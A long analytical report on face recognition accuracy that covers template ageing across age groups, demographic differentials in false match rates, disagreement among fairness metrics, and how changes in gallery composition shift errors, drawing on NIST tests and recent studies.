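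By the same calculation, women who enrolled after 60 have the steepest decline between years 10 and 15, about 0.39 standard deviations, and their miss rate nearly doubles.

The people in the table are not the same from one column to the next. For women who enrolled at 16 to 18, the miss rate with a threshold falls from 23.4% after 14 years to 18.4% after 15, though another year of ageing should not make faces easier to match. If the searches were split evenly, each cell would hold about 45,000, far too many for chance to explain a drop of that size, so differences in the people or the photographs must explain it. Small differences between neighbouring cells therefore deserve little weight, but the gap between teenagers and adults is much too large to dismiss for this reason.

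Error rates also depend on the software. Grother compared results for algorithms from NEC, IDEMIA and Clearview AI and concluded that some were "much better" than others. An August 2023 algorithm from Panasonic also had higher miss rates for teenagers and a slow rise between 10 and 15 years, so the pattern is not limited to one developer. Clearview's 22.3% for boys lies between the 10.9% and 48.7% that trueface_000 produces under the two counting rules. Buyers comparing algorithms have to check that the figures use the same counting rule and an equally strict threshold.

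Good software can recognise an adult even when the photographs were taken many years apart. Grother enrolled his own 2004 portrait in a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten recent algorithms. A search using a 2021 photograph returned the portrait as the top candidate with a high score. The test covered only one man's face, and Grother lists long-term ageing and children among the remaining sources of error in face recognition, along with very poor images and injury.

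### What the mugshot studies measured

Earlier evidence came mainly from American police photographs. *Longitudinal Study of Automatic Face Recognition* (Best-Rowden and Jain, 2017) used 147,784 mugshots of 18,007 people from the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida, and 31,852 images of 5,636 people from another law enforcement source. *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging* (Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain, 2017) repeated the work with newer software, using the same Florida images and 82,450 mugshots of 9,572 people from the Michigan State Police.

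Everyone in the Florida and Michigan collections was at least 18 at enrolment and had several photographs spread over at least five years. More than four-fifths were men. Deb and colleagues compared each person's first photograph with all the later ones and fitted a mixed-effects model. Earlier researchers had mostly sorted people into age bands and reported an error rate for each, as in NIST's table. Deb and colleagues objected that such rates cannot be used to tell how any individual's scores change.

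Best-Rowden and Jain estimated that, at an FMR of 0.01%, 99% of people would stay above the threshold for 6.5 years in the Florida data and 5.5 years in the other collection. Deb and colleagues later estimated limits of 10.5 and 8.5 years. They got the 10.5-year limit using the Florida mugshots and a newer version of the same commercial matcher, so the software upgrade accounted for four of those years.

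Scores fell about as fast with the newer version as with the older one, by 0.143 and 0.136 standard deviations a year respectively. Each figure uses the spread of that version's own scores, so the small difference means little. But the fitted models imply that the threshold was about 2.8 standard deviations below the average same-person score with the newer version, compared with about 1.8 with the older one, so scores had further to fall before the system rejected anyone.

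The 99% figure applies to people's trend lines, not to individual attempts. Someone whose line is well above the threshold can still fail on a day when the photograph is poor. Given the model's estimates of how much scores scatter around their trend lines, and assuming normally distributed scores, about 1.7% of single comparisons would fall below the threshold at 10.5 years, compared with about 0.5% of trend lines. These percentages are rough because Deb and colleagues found that the scatter was not normal.

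People also differed in how fast their scores fell. In the Florida data, the average person took seven years to lose one standard deviation. Individual rates of decline had a standard deviation of 0.06 a year, so roughly 2% of people were losing at least 0.26 a year, enough to lose one standard deviation in under four years.

Sex affected the starting score much more than how fast it fell. Men in Florida began 0.43 standard deviations above women of the same race, and their scores fell only 0.009 a year faster. At that rate the women would need almost 50 years to catch up. White people's scores fell 0.031 a year faster than Black people's in Florida, and 0.029 and 0.025 faster in Michigan with two matchers. Best-Rowden and Jain had also concluded that demographic differences in the rate of change were marginal. An agency that finds more rejections among its female members after ten years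 shouldn't assume that their templates are ageing faster.

The 2017 mugshot studies tested a much easier task than a large search, so their limits are a poor guide to how long a template will last in one. Deb and colleagues expected about 1% of people to fall below the threshold after 8.5 to 10.5 years, while trueface_000 misses 4.9% of men who enrolled at 31 to 45 when it searches for them ten years after enrolment. This doesn't show that face recognition has got worse, because the thresholds are so different. Keeping the FPIR at 0.1% in a gallery of 1.6 million requires an FMR of about 6 in 10 billion if the comparisons are independent, which is some 160,000 times stricter than the 0.01% used in the mugshot studies. Without a threshold, trueface_000 still ranks the right man first in 99% of those searches.

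### Two narrower studies of adults

Mugshots and border photographs come from many cameras. In *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that source of variation by photographing volunteers in one studio with fixed lighting. They recruited 492 people at the Biometric Evaluation Center (BEZ), on a university campus near Bonn, Germany, and analysed 2,476 frontal photographs from June 2022 to February 2025.

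The changes were tiny with the two commercial algorithms. On one algorithm's scale of 0 to 1, pairs of images of the same person averaged 0.989 and pairs of different people 0.055. Compared with the first image, a person's scores were lower by an average of 0.0093 in the first year, 0.0149 in the second and 0.0155 in the third. At a threshold of 0.755, which the researchers thought realistic, the third-year loss used up about 6% of the available margin. Scores varied more from day to day than over the whole period. Scores from the open-source algorithms declined more steeply.

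Even this small decline is partly an artefact. Schulz and colleagues measured each loss against the score of the first image compared with itself, which no new photograph can equal. They also included those self-comparisons in the first-year average, so at least a quarter of the first-year losses are zero. Without the self-comparisons, the first-year loss would be at least 0.0124, and the further decline by the third year would be at most about 0.003.

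The study is more useful for measuring how little adult faces change in two or three years than for forecasting change over ten. Only 264 comparisons came from the third year, and the researchers fitted one straight line to everyone, so the mix of returning volunteers could affect the slope. The average participant was 31, no one was under 18, and the study gives no ageing results by sex or age. Camera angle had a far larger effect than time. None of the frontal comparisons fell below the threshold, but the system rejected 17% of comparisons between frontal images and images taken from 45 degrees below, mostly because it could not make a template.

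*Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* (2025) measures change over much longer periods, in templates small enough for a smart card. The method reduces a neural network's output to 64 or 128 numbers and keeps only the sign of each, giving a string of bits. Two templates of the same person should differ in few bits. The paper uses photographs of 566 people from AgeDB, a public collection with verified ages, and fits a separate line for each person to show how the number of differing bits changes with the age gap between photographs.

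The median person's template drifted by 1.36 bits per decade with the 64-bit code (95% CI 1.11 to 1.66) and by 2.57 bits with the 128-bit code (95% CI 2.05 to 3.14), which is about 2% of the code in both cases. The paper recommends short codes as "inherently more age-stable", but this is true only if the system allows the same number of wrong bits regardless of code length. A 128-bit system would normally allow more, and the longer code was more accurate in every age band.

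The paper is least reliable on accuracy by age. Its text gives the oldest people the highest equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common. Its table shows the opposite, with 64-bit rates of 4.7% for people aged 18 to 29 and 3.3% for those aged 50 and over. The paper also reports that the system accepted fewer than 1% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1%, which is worse than guessing and inconsistent with those equal error rates. The drift figures do not depend on this analysis, but photographs taken decades apart usually differ in camera and setting as well as in the person's age, so some of the 2% may not come from changes in people's faces.

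### Infants and toddlers

Very young children are hard to recognise even when the template is new. For *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers*, Hossain, Sumi and Schuckers (2026) photographed 30 children under three in up to seven sessions over about two years. They tested four open-source models at an FMR of 0.1%. The table gives the FNMR of MagFace, the most accurate of the four overall.

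| Age at enrolment | FNMR within 4 months | FNMR after 20–24 months | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 69.3% | 85.1% | 0.49 |
| 1–1.5 years | 56.7% | 70.5% | 0.68 |
| 2.5–3 years | 35.3% | 48.9% | 0.79 |

Permanence here is measured against a baseline of the first four months. The software recognised the youngest babies poorly from the start, and their templates also went out of date faster. Their acceptance rate fell by half over those four months, while the oldest toddlers' rate fell by about a fifth.

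It is hard to say how much of the initial failure is due to the babies' faces changing quickly, because pictures that vary a lot would also produce low scores a few months later. All four models accepted over 90% of genuine pairs from within one session, but some of those pictures were near-duplicates taken moments apart. At later sessions the children might be crying, asleep or turned away, and the photographer used a handheld camera and whatever background was there.

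The sample is also too small to support such precise results, since the 630 photographs show an average of only five children per age group. Hossain and colleagues tried to reduce the decline by training an additional network to keep information about identity and discard information about the session an image came from. For the oldest toddlers, acceptance after 20 to 24 months rose from 51.1% to 63.6%. They tested this on the 20% of children they had left out of the training, which was six children across all ages. The method would be interesting to try on a larger group, but six children are too few to establish how well it works.

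### Fingerprints

Fingerprint scores also fall over time, but the decline rarely leads to rejections. In *Longitudinal study of fingerprint recognition*, Yoon and Jain (2015) analysed the records of 15,597 people over up to 12 years. According to Deb and colleagues, scores for the same finger declined, but accuracy remained stable at false match rates between 0.01% and 0.00001%. Schulz and colleagues add that accuracy remained stable only if the prints were of high quality.

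The explanation is probably the same as for the newer mugshot matcher: good prints start so far above the threshold that twelve years of decline does not bring them down to it. Poor prints start much closer to the threshold. Differences between devices in Harvey and colleagues' seven-year study suggest that the scanner also affects how far above the threshold a print starts.

Poor fingerprints are common among the very young and the very old, and they are easily mistaken for a sign of template ageing. An old person's ridges may be worn and their skin dry, so the scanner records a faint or broken pattern. This is an effect of the person's age, so a new template would be just as faint as the old one.

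Measuring same-day errors for each age group first helps separate the effect of a person's age from the effect of time since enrolment. In an invented example, 40-year-olds have a false non-match rate of 0.5% on the day of enrolment and 0.8% seven years later, while 75-year-olds have rates of 4.0% and 4.4%. An agency with only the later figures would see the older group rejected more than five times as often and might order new templates for all of them. But seven years added only 0.4 percentage points to the older group's error rate, compared with 0.3 points for the 40-year-olds. A better scanner or a choice of finger would help the older group much more than new templates would.

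In small children, the ridges are intact but narrow and close together, so a device designed for adults may fail to separate them. Children also have more trouble holding still. Hossain and colleagues cite an early test in which trained experts could identify only 10 of 51 newborns from their footprints, a method that many hospitals still use. Smudged ink and tiny ridges are enough to explain this result without any change in the skin. Later researchers used high-resolution sensors and reached 83% accuracy with infants' palmprints and 67.7% with footprints.

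Elapsed time also has a real effect, because fingers grow. As a finger gets bigger, the details of its ridges move further apart but keep the same arrangement, so software that relies on fixed distances will give lower scores each year. Enlarging the old print can in principle correct for much of this, but it cannot restore ridges that the first scan missed.

### Where the losses fall

In the trueface_000 results, people who enrolled at 18 or younger make up four of the fourteen groups. If every group made the same number of searches after ten years, those four would produce 58% of the misses when a threshold is applied. The four groups of men who enrolled after 21 would produce 11%. An operator with few members who enrolled as teenagers would see a much lower overall miss rate than one with many, even if both used the same software on photographs of the same age.

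Better software can reduce these losses considerably. For adults, it raised the mugshot matcher's limit from 6.5 to 10.5 years. Whether it can help teenagers as much is less clear. An adult's score declines gradually, so a wider margin adds years at a fairly predictable rate. When a boy enrols at 14, most of the change in his face happens within a few years, and the margin has to be large enough to absorb all of it.

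NIST's results begin ten years after enrolment, so they also don't separate the effects of age from those of ageing. With trueface_000, women who enrolled at 31 to 45 have a miss rate of 7.7% at ten years, against 4.9% for men, but some of that gap may have existed at enrolment. The mugshot studies make this likely, since women's scores there were lower than men's from the start and declined no faster. Those studies included only adults, so they can't provide the same check for teenagers.

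The age of the photographs causes a similar problem. A search in 2026 across a 15-year gap needs an enrolment photograph from 2011 or earlier, so longer gaps also mean older cameras. The women over 60 whose miss rate nearly doubled were those still flying at 75 or older, who may be healthier than others their age. To measure how much a new template would help them, NIST would need to repeat the searches with pairs of photographs taken only weeks apart, of people already that old.

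## Why one threshold gives groups different error rates

A threshold has to be loose enough to match people whose faces have changed, but strict enough to reject strangers. Recognition software gives pairs of strangers higher similarity scores in some groups than in others, so the same threshold produces more false matches in those groups. A difference in the rate of false matches or missed matches between groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or origin is called a demographic differential.

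### How a small shift multiplies false matches

Suppose that scores for pairs of different people in one group follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). With a threshold of 4, the false match rate (FMR) is 1 − Φ(4), or about 0.003%. In a second group, the mean is 0.5 higher. The two distributions overlap by 80% and look similar on a chart, but the second group's FMR is 1 − Φ(3.5), or 0.023%, about seven times as high.

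| Threshold | FMR, first group | FMR, second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 160 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 4,300 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 290,000 | 11.9 |

A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate for both groups but increases the ratio between their rates, at least when the scores follow a normal distribution. Because the ratio depends on the threshold, it means little unless the threshold is also reported.

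Error rates can differ even when the groups' average scores are the same. If the second group had a mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 1.15, its FMR would be about eight times the first group's, because only extreme scores reach the threshold. Solano, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Tails when Comparing Distributions*, argue that existing fairness measures often miss such differences in very accurate systems, and propose a measure that gives extra weight to the tails.

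A group's same-person scores may be higher too. If they average 7 in the first group and 7.5 in the second, the FNMR is 0.13% for the first group and 0.02% for the second. Both the second group's members and impostors posing as them then get through the gate more easily.

Some tests hide this by giving each group its own threshold. To hold both groups to an FMR of 0.003%, a tester would use 4 for the first and 4.5 for the second. If same-person scores average 7 in both groups, the tester would then measure an FNMR of 0.13% for the first and 0.62% for the second. At a real gate with a single threshold of 4, both groups have an FNMR of 0.13%, but the second group's FMR is seven times the first's. Grother and colleagues complained in 2019 that most academic studies fixed the false positive rate rather than the threshold.

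Some studies set each group's threshold where accuracy for that group is highest. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports such figures for comparison with older work but strongly discourages their use, because they make systems look fairer than they are. Its main results follow the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, which recommends using one threshold for everyone, as most working systems do.

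### Bad pictures and similar strangers

False rejections depend heavily on the photograph. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which reports group differences in its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE, formerly FRVT), gives two examples. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, or too much light can overexpose pale skin. A camera that staff do not adjust for very tall or very short people will photograph them at an angle. An operator can fix both problems with better lights or a movable camera, without changing the software.

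Better photography would help much less with false matches, because their rates differ between groups even in excellent portraits. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides updated in December 2025, attributes the differences to developers' failure to train their algorithms on diverse faces and to equalise false positive rates during training. In response to some critics who said NIST's test images were unrealistically good, the slides state that the high false match rates occur even without poor images, and that poor images may widen or narrow the gaps depending on the algorithm.

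The best evidence that training data contributes to these differences comes from algorithms developed in China. Most software in NIST's 2019 tests produced many false matches among East Asian people, but some of the Chinese algorithms produced few. This evidence is only suggestive, because commercial developers rarely describe their training sets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows which aspects of appearance, such as skin tone or facial structure, account for the differences.

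Training data may not fully explain the age differences either. Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to confuse children under 13 with one another, because their distinctive features may not have fully developed. If so, young children's faces give any algorithm less information for telling them apart.

### NIST's 2019 study

Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: police mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures taken at border crossings. The first three were good quality, but the border pictures were worse because officers had little time and no control over the surroundings.

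Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the application photographs, false positive rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for those born in Eastern Europe. In the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had more false positives than men, though this gap was smaller than the one between ethnic groups. Children and the elderly had more false positives than middle-aged adults.

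False negatives followed a different pattern, which depended on the type of photograph. In the mugshots, false negative rates were higher for Asian and American Indian people than for white and Black people. In the border pictures, they were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. Grother and colleagues attributed the change to image quality, since police photograph suspects with equipment designed to work for all races. The explanation is plausible, but Black Americans and travellers born in Africa are different populations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of image quality.

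*What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, a response to the study from the Security Industry Association, a trade body, pointed out a puzzling outlier. One of the most accurate algorithms had an FMR of about 1% for people born in Somalia but only 0.07% for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia. The association suspected differences in the photographs or mistakes in the identity records. Mislabelled records are a serious possibility, since they make correct matches look false. They could explain an extreme result for one country, but are unlikely to explain a pattern across several regions and most algorithms.

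### Current results

NIST now publishes the best and worst group for every algorithm in its one-to-one tests. It divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, and compares high-quality portraits of different people in the same group. Each algorithm's threshold gives an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000.

Detailed charts for one algorithm, innovatrics_011, allow a comparison in which one characteristic changes at a time.

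| Group | FMR | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20–35 | 1 in 16,000 | |
| Nigerian men aged 20–35 | 1 in 2,800 | about 6 times |
| Nigerian women aged 20–35 | 1 in 850 | about 3 times |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 | about 12 times |

The last group's rate is about 220 times the first's, and age accounts for the largest step in that increase. The figures are approximate. Another chart for the same algorithm and threshold, in Grother's 2026 talk, gives Polish men in that age band an FMR of 1 in 24,000, so a difference of less than a factor of two between groups may not be meaningful. Even the Polish men's rates are above or close to the nominal 1 in 33,000, probably because strangers of the same sex, age and origin look more alike than strangers picked at random.

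Age matters in a long-lived system because members grow older while their countries of birth stay the same. The effect depends on the age shown in the photographs. When the software compares a Nigerian woman over 65 with a stranger's template made at age 20 to 35, the FMR is only about 1 in 7,000. If an agency re-enrols its oldest members, the new templates will match their own faces more easily, but also those of strangers their age. With this algorithm, a new template of a Nigerian woman over 65 is about 100 times as likely to match another woman of her age as a template from her youth would be.

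Other algorithms have much smaller gaps. According to Paravision's *A Critical Choice*, an undated promotional article by a US developer, the company's software had an FMR of 0.086% in its worst group. Among NIST's top 25 algorithms, the next best had a worst-group rate more than five times as high, and the worst had a rate more than 24 times as high, at over 2%. Paravision had an interest in choosing a flattering comparison, but even its own figure is almost 30 times the overall rate of 0.003%.

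NIST's tests of one-to-many search show a similar spread. NIST searched a gallery of 727,975 border photographs of 349,746 adults from four regions, using 858,098 higher-quality photographs. At the threshold used, the false positive identification rate was 0.2% for women born in Eastern Europe. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, so roughly 40% of searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery wrongly returned someone. The gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of the East European women.

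Error rates still differ between groups despite rapid gains in accuracy. Singal reported in August 2026 that the leading algorithms' results on the older benchmarks were becoming more similar, and that developers were competing more on group differences and difficult photographs (*NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*). NIST's September update changed the leaders on several benchmarks, but demographic disparities persisted (Singal, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, 2026). When overall error rates are nearly equal, buyers learn more by comparing the error rates for the worst-performing group than by comparing the averages more precisely.

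### Three summary measures

Fifty rates per algorithm are hard to compare, so researchers reduce them to a single number. For *n* groups with error rates *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and a mean rate of *x̄*, NIST's tables include these three:

- worst-to-best ratio = max(*x*) / min(*x*)
- worst over geometric mean = max(*x*) / (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*)
- Gini coefficient = [*n*/(*n* − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

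The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how unevenly errors are spread across groups. It is 0 when every group has the same error rate and 1 when one group has all the errors. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024) includes the factor *n*/(*n* − 1) in its formula, where *n* is the number of groups. Without this factor, the coefficient tends to understate inequality when there are few groups. Some published figures may omit it, so values from different sources are not always comparable.

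Suppose system B has FMRs of 4, 4, 4 and 20 per 100,000 in four groups. The worst-to-best ratio is 20/4, or 5. The geometric mean is (4 × 4 × 4 × 20)^(1/4), or 5.98, and the worst rate is 3.34 times that. The Gini coefficient uses a double sum of the differences between groups. Three pairs differ by 16 and each is counted twice, so the sum is 96. With a mean of 8, the coefficient is (4/3) × 96/(2 × 16 × 8), or 0.50. The table compares system B with two others.

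| System | FMRs per 100,000 | Worst-to-best | Worst over geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 1.86 | 0.30 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 20 | 5 | 3.34 | 0.50 |
| C | 1, 1, 10, 10 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.55 |

A different system is least fair under each measure. The worst-to-best ratio is highest for A, where one group has an unusually low rate. B does worst when the worst rate is compared with the geometric mean, because one of its groups has an unusually high rate. The Gini coefficient is highest for C, whose groups split into two halves with different rates.

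Yet nobody would be worse off under C than under A, even though the Gini coefficient nearly doubles. Two groups have lower rates, one has the same rate, and another's rate falls from 12 to 1. All three measures describe only relative differences, so none would change if every rate were a thousand times higher, and they are useful only alongside the rates themselves.

Earlier measures had other weaknesses. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, which combines the largest differences between groups in FMR and in FNMR. Howard (2022) objected that the two rates have very different scales. If FMRs range from 0.001% to 0.1% and FNMRs from 1% to 2%, the hundredfold gap in false matches adds only 0.1 percentage points, while the twofold gap in false rejections adds 1 point. Ratios avoid that problem but have no upper limit, and the worst-to-best ratio is undefined when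 the best group has no errors, which can happen by chance in a small group. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested these measures on real error rates and proposed one based on the Gini coefficient.

NIST states that the 2024 edition of ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires both the Gini coefficient and the worst rate divided by the geometric mean. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that the standard also calls for differences and ratios for each group and prescribes no single measure of fairness.

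### Research on the disagreement

The testing company Fime and academic partners compared 19 fairness measures under varied conditions. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* concludes that the right measure depends on the type of bias being assessed, and Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports that no single measure was reliable. The reason, as the invented systems above show, is that a measure sensitive to one badly served group can miss a system that serves half the groups well and half badly.

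Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, reaches a similar conclusion from much weaker evidence. He tested two face recognition models on a public set of photographs with no demographic labels, and grouped the people by the first letter of their names. He then calculated an index of disagreement between measures such as accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate, and obtained 0.99 to 1.14, where 0 means perfect agreement.

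Alsayed's example casts doubt on the index. In his table of four groups, accuracy falls steadily from the first group to the last while both error rates rise, so the same groups do worst on all three measures. But if his formula ranks accuracy from low to high, as it does the error rates, the index for this table is 0.91, because high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad. Replacing accuracy with the share of wrong decisions reduces the index to 0.02. Much of the disagreement he reports could therefore be an artefact of this ranking.

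The choice of groups can matter as much as the choice of formula. *Beyond base metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) draws attention to a step that most discussions of fairness overlook, in which an analyst combines many subgroup rates and pairwise gaps into one figure. NIST's 50 groups produce 1,225 pairs. An analyst who compared only men with women, averaging over every age and region, would not see the rate of 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

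### When a small rate matters

The Security Industry Association argued that large ratios make small problems look serious. In one of NIST's examples, the FMR was 0.1% for Black women, 0.025% for Black men and 0.01% for white men. The highest rate is ten times the lowest, but it is still one in a thousand. On the US mugshots, only 4 of 116 algorithms had an FMR above 1% for any group defined by sex or race.

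The argument is good for a one-to-one check with few impostors. If 1,000 impostors a year tried to pass as white men and another 1,000 as Black women, the system would accept one from the first group every ten years and one from the second every year. The agency loses some security, but its other problems are probably more serious. NIST gives the example of a pharmacy that uses face recognition to control who dispenses drugs. Nearly everyone who uses the system is who they claim to be, so false rejections matter more from day to day.

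The association also stressed that the best algorithms had "undetectable" differences. Grother and colleagues used that word only for false positives in one-to-many search, and only for some developers' algorithms (six suppliers, by the association's count). Those algorithms' results show that large gaps are avoidable, which is a reason to choose software carefully, but they don't apply to a system that uses a different algorithm.

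Even a small false positive rate per comparison matters in searches, because each search compares one person with everyone in the gallery. In NIST's tests, about 40% of searches for East Asian women produced a false positive, compared with one in 500 for East European women at the same threshold. Who is harmed also depends on how the system is used. At a boarding gate, a false positive mainly harms the airline, which may carry a stowaway. At a stadium that checks tens of thousands of visitors against a list of banned fans, nearly all the visitors are innocent, and a false positive can get one of them thrown out or detained.

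The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in this way from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Federal regulators found thousands of false matches, with higher rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. They banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. The algorithm was only part of the cause, because Rite Aid also used poor photographs, trained its staff badly and installed the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

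Wrongful arrests are harder to attribute to a threshold because investigators often search without one, so a group's higher false match rate may not be the cause. By March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine such arrests, mostly of Black people, though the Security Industry Association wrote that American police had used face recognition for more than a decade without a known mistaken arrest. In one of the nine cases, Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police arrested him based on a match to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, with no evidence to corroborate it.

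## How a changing mix of people moves errors and hides them

Because error rates differ between groups, a system's overall error rate can change when only the mix of people changes. It can also stay the same while errors in one small group rise sharply.

### An average that does not move

If group *g* makes a share *w* of all uses and has an error rate *e*, then

overall error = Σ *w*ᵍ *e*ᵍ.

In the invented case below, group B doubles its share of uses while its error rate triples.

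| | Share of uses | Error rate | Failures as a share of all uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95% → 90% | 1% → 0.5% | 0.95% → 0.45% |
| Group B | 5% → 10% | 2% → 6% | 0.10% → 0.60% |
| Everyone | 100% | 1.05% → 1.05% | 1.05% → 1.05% |

The overall failure rate is 1.05% both times, but B's share of failures has risen from just under 10% to 57%.

Each group's share must be its share of the cases used to calculate the error rate. For the FNMR, those cases are genuine attempts, not members. A group with 5% of the members that travels twice as often as everyone else makes about 9.5% of the attempts.

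An analyst can split a change in the average into a composition part and a within-group part. One common method weights each change by the midpoint of the other quantity:

change = Σ (change in *w*) × (mean of old and new *e*) + Σ (mean of old and new *w*) × (change in *e*).

For the composition part, A contributes −0.05 × 0.75, or −0.0375 percentage points, and B contributes 0.05 × 4, or +0.2. The total, +0.1625 points, is positive because more uses now come from the group with more errors. For the within-group part, A contributes 0.925 × (−0.5), or −0.4625, and B contributes 0.075 × 4, or +0.3. The total is −0.1625, so the two parts cancel.

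The within-group total is also an average, and it hides the same failure. It is negative, which suggests that the system has improved, even though B's error rate has tripled. Reports of the split should therefore show each group's contribution.

The size of the two parts also depends on the weights. If the analyst measures the change in shares using the old error rates and the change in error rates using the new shares, the parts are +0.05 and −0.05. The opposite choice gives +0.275 and −0.275. B both grew and got worse, and some of its extra failures required both changes, so no calculation can assign them wholly to either one. The midpoint method divides them equally, which is a reasonable convention if the analyst uses it every year.

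A changing mix of users can also make an improving system look worse. Suppose errors per use fall by a tenth in both groups, from 1% to 0.9% in A and from 5% to 4.5% in B. If B's share of use meanwhile grows from 10% to 30%, the overall rate rises from 1.40% to 1.98%. An operator who saw only the overall rate might replace software that had improved for both groups.

### False positives and the make-up of the gallery

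In a search, the composition of the gallery matters too. Grother predicts the number of false positives by multiplying three things: who gets searched, who falsely matches whom, and who is enrolled. In matrix form,

expected false positives = **p**ᵀ **F** **g** = Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢ FMRᵢⱼ *g*ⱼ.

Here *p*ᵢ is the number of searches for people in group *i* who are not enrolled, *g*ⱼ is the number of gallery entries from group *j*, and FMRᵢⱼ is the false match rate when the software compares someone from group *i* with someone from group *j*. The matrix **F** depends on the algorithm and the threshold, but *p*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ can change every day even if the software stays the same.

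Grother's example has a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate (FMR) is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. The agency runs 1,000 searches for each sex. In the last column, the gallery has 50,000 women and 50,000 men, while its total size and the software stay the same.

| | 20,000 women, 80,000 men | 50,000 women, 50,000 men |
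|---|---|---|
| Expected false positives per search for a woman | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Expected false positives per search for a man | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Total from 1,000 searches for each sex | 200 + 8 = 208 | 500 + 5 = 505 |

Women are a fifth of the first gallery, but searches for women produce 200 of the 208 false positives. Balancing the gallery more than doubles the total number of false positives.

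A group that grows in the gallery usually grows among the people searched too, and the two increases multiply. If the first agency doubled both the number of women enrolled and the number of searches for women, it could expect 800 false positives from those searches, four times as many as before. NIST warns that group differences are magnified this way when both the gallery and the searches include the affected group.

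Grother's matrix simplifies by setting the false positive rates between groups to zero. NIST found far fewer false positives between groups than within them in its search tests, but it had deliberately chosen people from regions far apart. An agency whose users come from neighbouring countries would have to measure the rates between groups before treating them as zero.

The formula gives an expected count of false candidates, whereas the FPIR counts each search only once. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that a search for someone in group *i* returns at least one stranger is

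FPIRᵢ = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − FMRᵢⱼ)^*g*ⱼ,

which becomes the familiar 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N* when one FMR applies to the whole gallery. For women in the first gallery the probability is 0.18, close to the expected count of 0.2. In the balanced gallery it is 0.39, well short of 0.5. The number of searches that return at least one stranger therefore rises from about 189 to 398, while the number of false candidates rises from 208 to 505. The first pair of figures is the better guide to how many people the errors affect, and the second to how many candidates someone has to review.

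Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, tested the probability formula on real faces. They used ArcFace, an open-source system, to compare photographs of about 13,000 people from MORPH, an academic collection. False matches were almost four times as likely between two women as between two men, and about a tenth as likely between a woman and a man as between two people of the same sex. They then built galleries that were evenly split between the sexes, 75% one sex, or 90% one sex.

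With a balanced gallery, women had more false positives, as the one-to-one rates would suggest. A mostly female gallery widened the gap. When the gallery was 75% male, the two sexes had nearly the same rate, and when it was 90% male, men had more false positives than women. The arithmetic explains the reversal. If two women are four times as likely to match falsely as two men, and matches between the sexes are ignored, men overtake women once they fill more than 80% of the gallery. (In Grother's example the difference is a hundredfold, so men would have to fill more than 99%.)

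The formula somewhat overestimated the false positive rates but predicted the ratio between men's and women's rates very accurately. The test used one algorithm and one collection, divided only by sex. Even so, it is good evidence that an operator can use the formula to estimate which group a change in the gallery will affect most. The formula is less reliable for predicting the exact number of false positives.

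A published FPIR for one gallery can therefore mislead an agency with a different one. The gallery in NIST's demographic search test had 27,994 women born in Eastern Europe and only 10,675 born in West Africa, yet one algorithm's FPIR was about 19 times as high for the West African women. Dividing each group's FPIR by its number of people in the gallery gives what NIST calls an "implied" false match rate, which was about 50 times as high for the West African women. If an agency with such a gallery enrolled enough West African women to match the number of East European women, their estimated FPIR under this formula would rise from about 4% to about 10%.

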